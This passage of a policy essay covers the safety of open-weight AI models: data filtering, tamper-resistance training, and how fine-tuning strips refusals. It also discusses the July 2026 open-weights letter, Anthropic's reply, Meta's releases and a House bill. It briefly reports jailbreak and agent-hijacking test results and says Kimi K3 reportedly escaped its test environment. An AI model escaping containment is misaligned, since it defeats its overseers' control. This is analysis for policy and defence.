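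The UK AI Security Institute tested this in 2025 with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, describes models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data filtered to remove the biology used as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training, and it did not significantly reduce the models' performance. The attackers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, about as much as 30,000 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each. By comparison, the attack that removed the refusals from Llama 3 8B took about five minutes.

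The same paper reports a serious gap in filtering. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model look it up. An agent with a browser may therefore recover much of what the filter removed. A larger model might also infer some missing facts from related ones, and results from models with 6.9 billion weights can't rule this out for models a hundred times larger.

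Filtering training data is easier for some subjects than others. A developer can remove papers on a few dangerous viruses and keep most of biology, though the model may then be less useful to vaccine researchers. Hacking relies on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to prevent it would probably ruin the model's ability to program. At the scale of the web, filters also miss some harmful material and remove some that is harmless. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported investigating filtering, but the Institute says that details of their current methods and how well they work aren't public.

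#### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain. In one method, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective. Ideally, retraining the model would cost an attacker more than starting with another one.

The results are much worse than those for filtering. The UK AI Security Institute found that people could undo the methods available in 2025 in minutes with a few dozen training examples. This is probably because the developer can simulate only some attacks, while a real attacker can keep changing the training data and settings until something works. Newer methods may do better, but a developer should assume that this kind of training will fail until motivated attackers have tried hard to break it and reported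 the resources they needed.

#### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Researchers are also trying to isolate dangerous knowledge during training. Their method steers what the model learns from hazardous documents into a small set of weights that the developer can delete before publication. The developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for trusted customers.

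*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov and colleagues, tried this with a small model trained on Wikipedia, using biology as the subject to remove. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after an older method that makes a finished model forget. That is an improvement, but the number of steps may still be small, and the model was far smaller than those that those developers now publish. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) describes newer research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training strategies as promising.

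None of these methods is guaranteed to work. The Institute's researchers considered data filtering and audits with full access to the weights to be among the most important measures available, and expected measures to work best together. Özcan and colleagues also want protections outside the model, such as stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger security for power grids, which work whichever model an attacker has.

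### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

These technical limits became a political issue in July 2026, when reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies and organisations published an open letter supporting open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives a total of more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that hadn't signed by 27 July.

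The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their main safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that many independent teams can examine an open model and find its faults, while a closed one can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, to fund shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

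Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He considers those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His first concern is that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. His second is that people might misuse strong models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models might be seriously misaligned. He thinks open weights can increase this second set of risks.

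He proposes three controls:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling
- deter the large-scale distillation of American models
- require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed

The first two would slow the development of strong models outside the reach of US law. Only the third would directly affect a developer's choice of release terms.

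Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about defence. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as his example. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. The signatories' argument is stronger in computer security. A programmer can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, and Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. But many users install fixes late or never, as the OpenClaw scans showed, so attackers may have the advantage there for a while too.

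Both sides say they want models tested. The signatories favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which suits products that a company can correct later. But if someone first demonstrates a harm using published weights, it is too late to withdraw them. Amodei would decide the question by testing models before release. Testing first seems better when the decision is irreversible, provided the tests cover modified versions and somebody can act on the results.

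Amodei doesn't specify what should happen when a model fails the test. If the developer may publish it anyway, the test only provides information; otherwise, the rule bans that model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi argues that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. A supporter of open weights could accept this and still want the limit set high enough to affect very few models.

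Amodei says model testing would have to be global to be effective, which requires China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Until China agrees to testing, people in the United States could download models that no American tester had approved. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed systems and give up leadership in open ones to other countries.

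Critics also suspect Anthropic's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. In response, Amodei proposes exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. That would protect most small developers, but not a small company that built a very strong model. The signatories also have interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and several of the others sell access to those models.

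### Concentration of power and dependence on one supplier

The signatories' argument about power doesn't depend on whether attackers or defenders prevail. If only a few companies control the best models, a theft, fault or bad decision at one of them can affect everyone who relies on that company. Those companies could also raise prices or decide which businesses get access. Open weights let customers choose their own host and keep using a model after its developer stops supporting it.

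The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave the letter's signatories a good example, because customers who had built products on the model could do nothing about it. Constantin observes that Anthropic made much the same argument at the time, a month before the letter. Hindustan Times reports that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access to American models have encouraged people to adopt Chinese open-weight ones.

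A customer with the weights of Fable 5 could have kept running it after the government suspended it, but so could a criminal, even if the government had good reason for the suspension. Having the weights protects users from both arbitrary and justified shutdowns, and no licence can limit that protection to the arbitrary ones.

Open weights also reduce dependence less than they appear to. Very few companies can afford to train a leading model, so users still rely on one of them to publish the next version. A customer running a model the size of Kimi K3 must also buy or rent expensive chips, so some power may move from AI laboratories to chipmakers and cloud companies. A business worried mainly about losing its supplier could sign contracts with two closed providers, or keep a smaller open model as a backup. The smaller model would keep essential services running if the main service were suspended,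 without anyone publishing the most dangerous capabilities.

Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control, so the two sides largely agree about ordinary models. They disagree about models that are useful to many businesses but dangerous in the hands of a few people. The case for publishing such a model is strongest when people distrust the companies or governments that would otherwise control it, and weakest when a single attacker could do enormous damage.

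### Meta's open and closed models

Meta signed the letter but doesn't publish all its models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. On 15 October it published the much larger Muse Spark Open, but it has kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

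This is a compromise between the options in the table. Meta keeps control of its strongest model while outside developers can still build on a fairly recent one. The compromise also fits badly with some of Meta's own arguments. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, Mark Zuckerberg has argued against a small number of companies controlling advanced AI. TechCentral.ie reports that he recently suggested it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Meta could reply that security justifies a one-generation gap, and that it is more open than laboratories that publish nothing comparable.

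Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the model is the most powerful open-weight model any American company has released. At one byte per weight, it takes up 816 gigabytes, and Meta says that two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can together run it. People with such machines don't need a host, so any safeguards a host might use wouldn't apply to them.

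Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because others can modify the weights. If that training mostly teaches the model to refuse, modifiers will probably be able to undo it. Meta also says the model met its release criteria, but it derived those criteria from its own safety framework, so outsiders face the same problem that Özcan and colleagues saw in OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss. MacCarthy, who favours a government review of such models, points out that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to security researchers, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

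Meta and Anthropic also see foreign use differently. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that, because he wants the centre of open-source AI to stay in the United States. Amodei worries more about what an authoritarian state could build. The two views can be compatible when a published model is well behind the leading ones, but are harder to reconcile as published models catch up.

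### The Manhattan Institute's proposed trade

Meta's releases are voluntary, so a company that builds on one can't be sure there will be another. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, see this uncertainty as a main reason developers choose Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Chinese models also tend to have more permissive licences. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models.

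The three propose that large American laboratories release capable open-weight models in exchange for protection from antitrust claims. The laboratories have asked Congress for this protection, called a safe harbour, because they want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, and competition law can make such cooperation risky. A laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to release the models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

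They argue that this would make the market more competitive below the best models, while the strongest ones stayed closed. It would also give ordinary users safer models to build on. In tests by CAISI, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also, on average, 12 times as likely to be hijacked. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness isn't the cause.

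The hijacking figure is more relevant here. A business that uses an agent wants it to ignore malicious instructions on a web page and has no reason to remove that protection. Resistance to jailbreaks matters less once weights are published, because a criminal can train the refusals away. More secure American models could therefore protect many honest users without depriving attackers of anything.

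Under the proposal, a model must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that it threatens its developer's intellectual property. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think that some models meet all three conditions, but they admit that the range may be narrow. It could disappear if Chinese open models become more capable every few months, because American releases would have to do the same to stay competitive. Each release may look acceptable because it adds little to what is already available.

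The release schedule could also conflict with the independent evaluation. Businesses want to know when the next model will arrive, but an evaluator who might reject it can't promise a date. The evaluation should take priority because a premature release is harder to correct than a late one.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress has begun considering a bill that would promote American open models without any such trade. The bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker entry *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed it on 1 September, sending it to the full committee. It would still have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature.

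*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a press release from the sponsor's office, describes a bill that would require the Department of Commerce to look for barriers that keep people from using American open models and work with companies and start-ups to remove them. The department would also have to publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering risks to personal data and supply chains, accuracy and censorship, safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would compare these models with American ones on adoption, cost, capability and performance.

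Supporters reasonably assume that people will use open-weight models from somewhere, so the United States has an interest in making good ones available and in telling the public about the faults of the others. Public tests of foreign models would help companies choose between them, and testers wouldn't need the developers' cooperation because anyone can download the weights.

*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, criticises the bill for double standards because it promotes American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but its objection has some force for misuse, because whether a modified model can help someone make a weapon does not depend on the model's origin. Origin does matter for some other risks, such as censorship or a developer's duty to cooperate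 with Chinese intelligence services.

The sponsor's summary of the bill includes no requirement for developers to test American models before publishing the weights. If Congress passed the bill in that form, more people might use American open models, but developers would still decide whether to release them.
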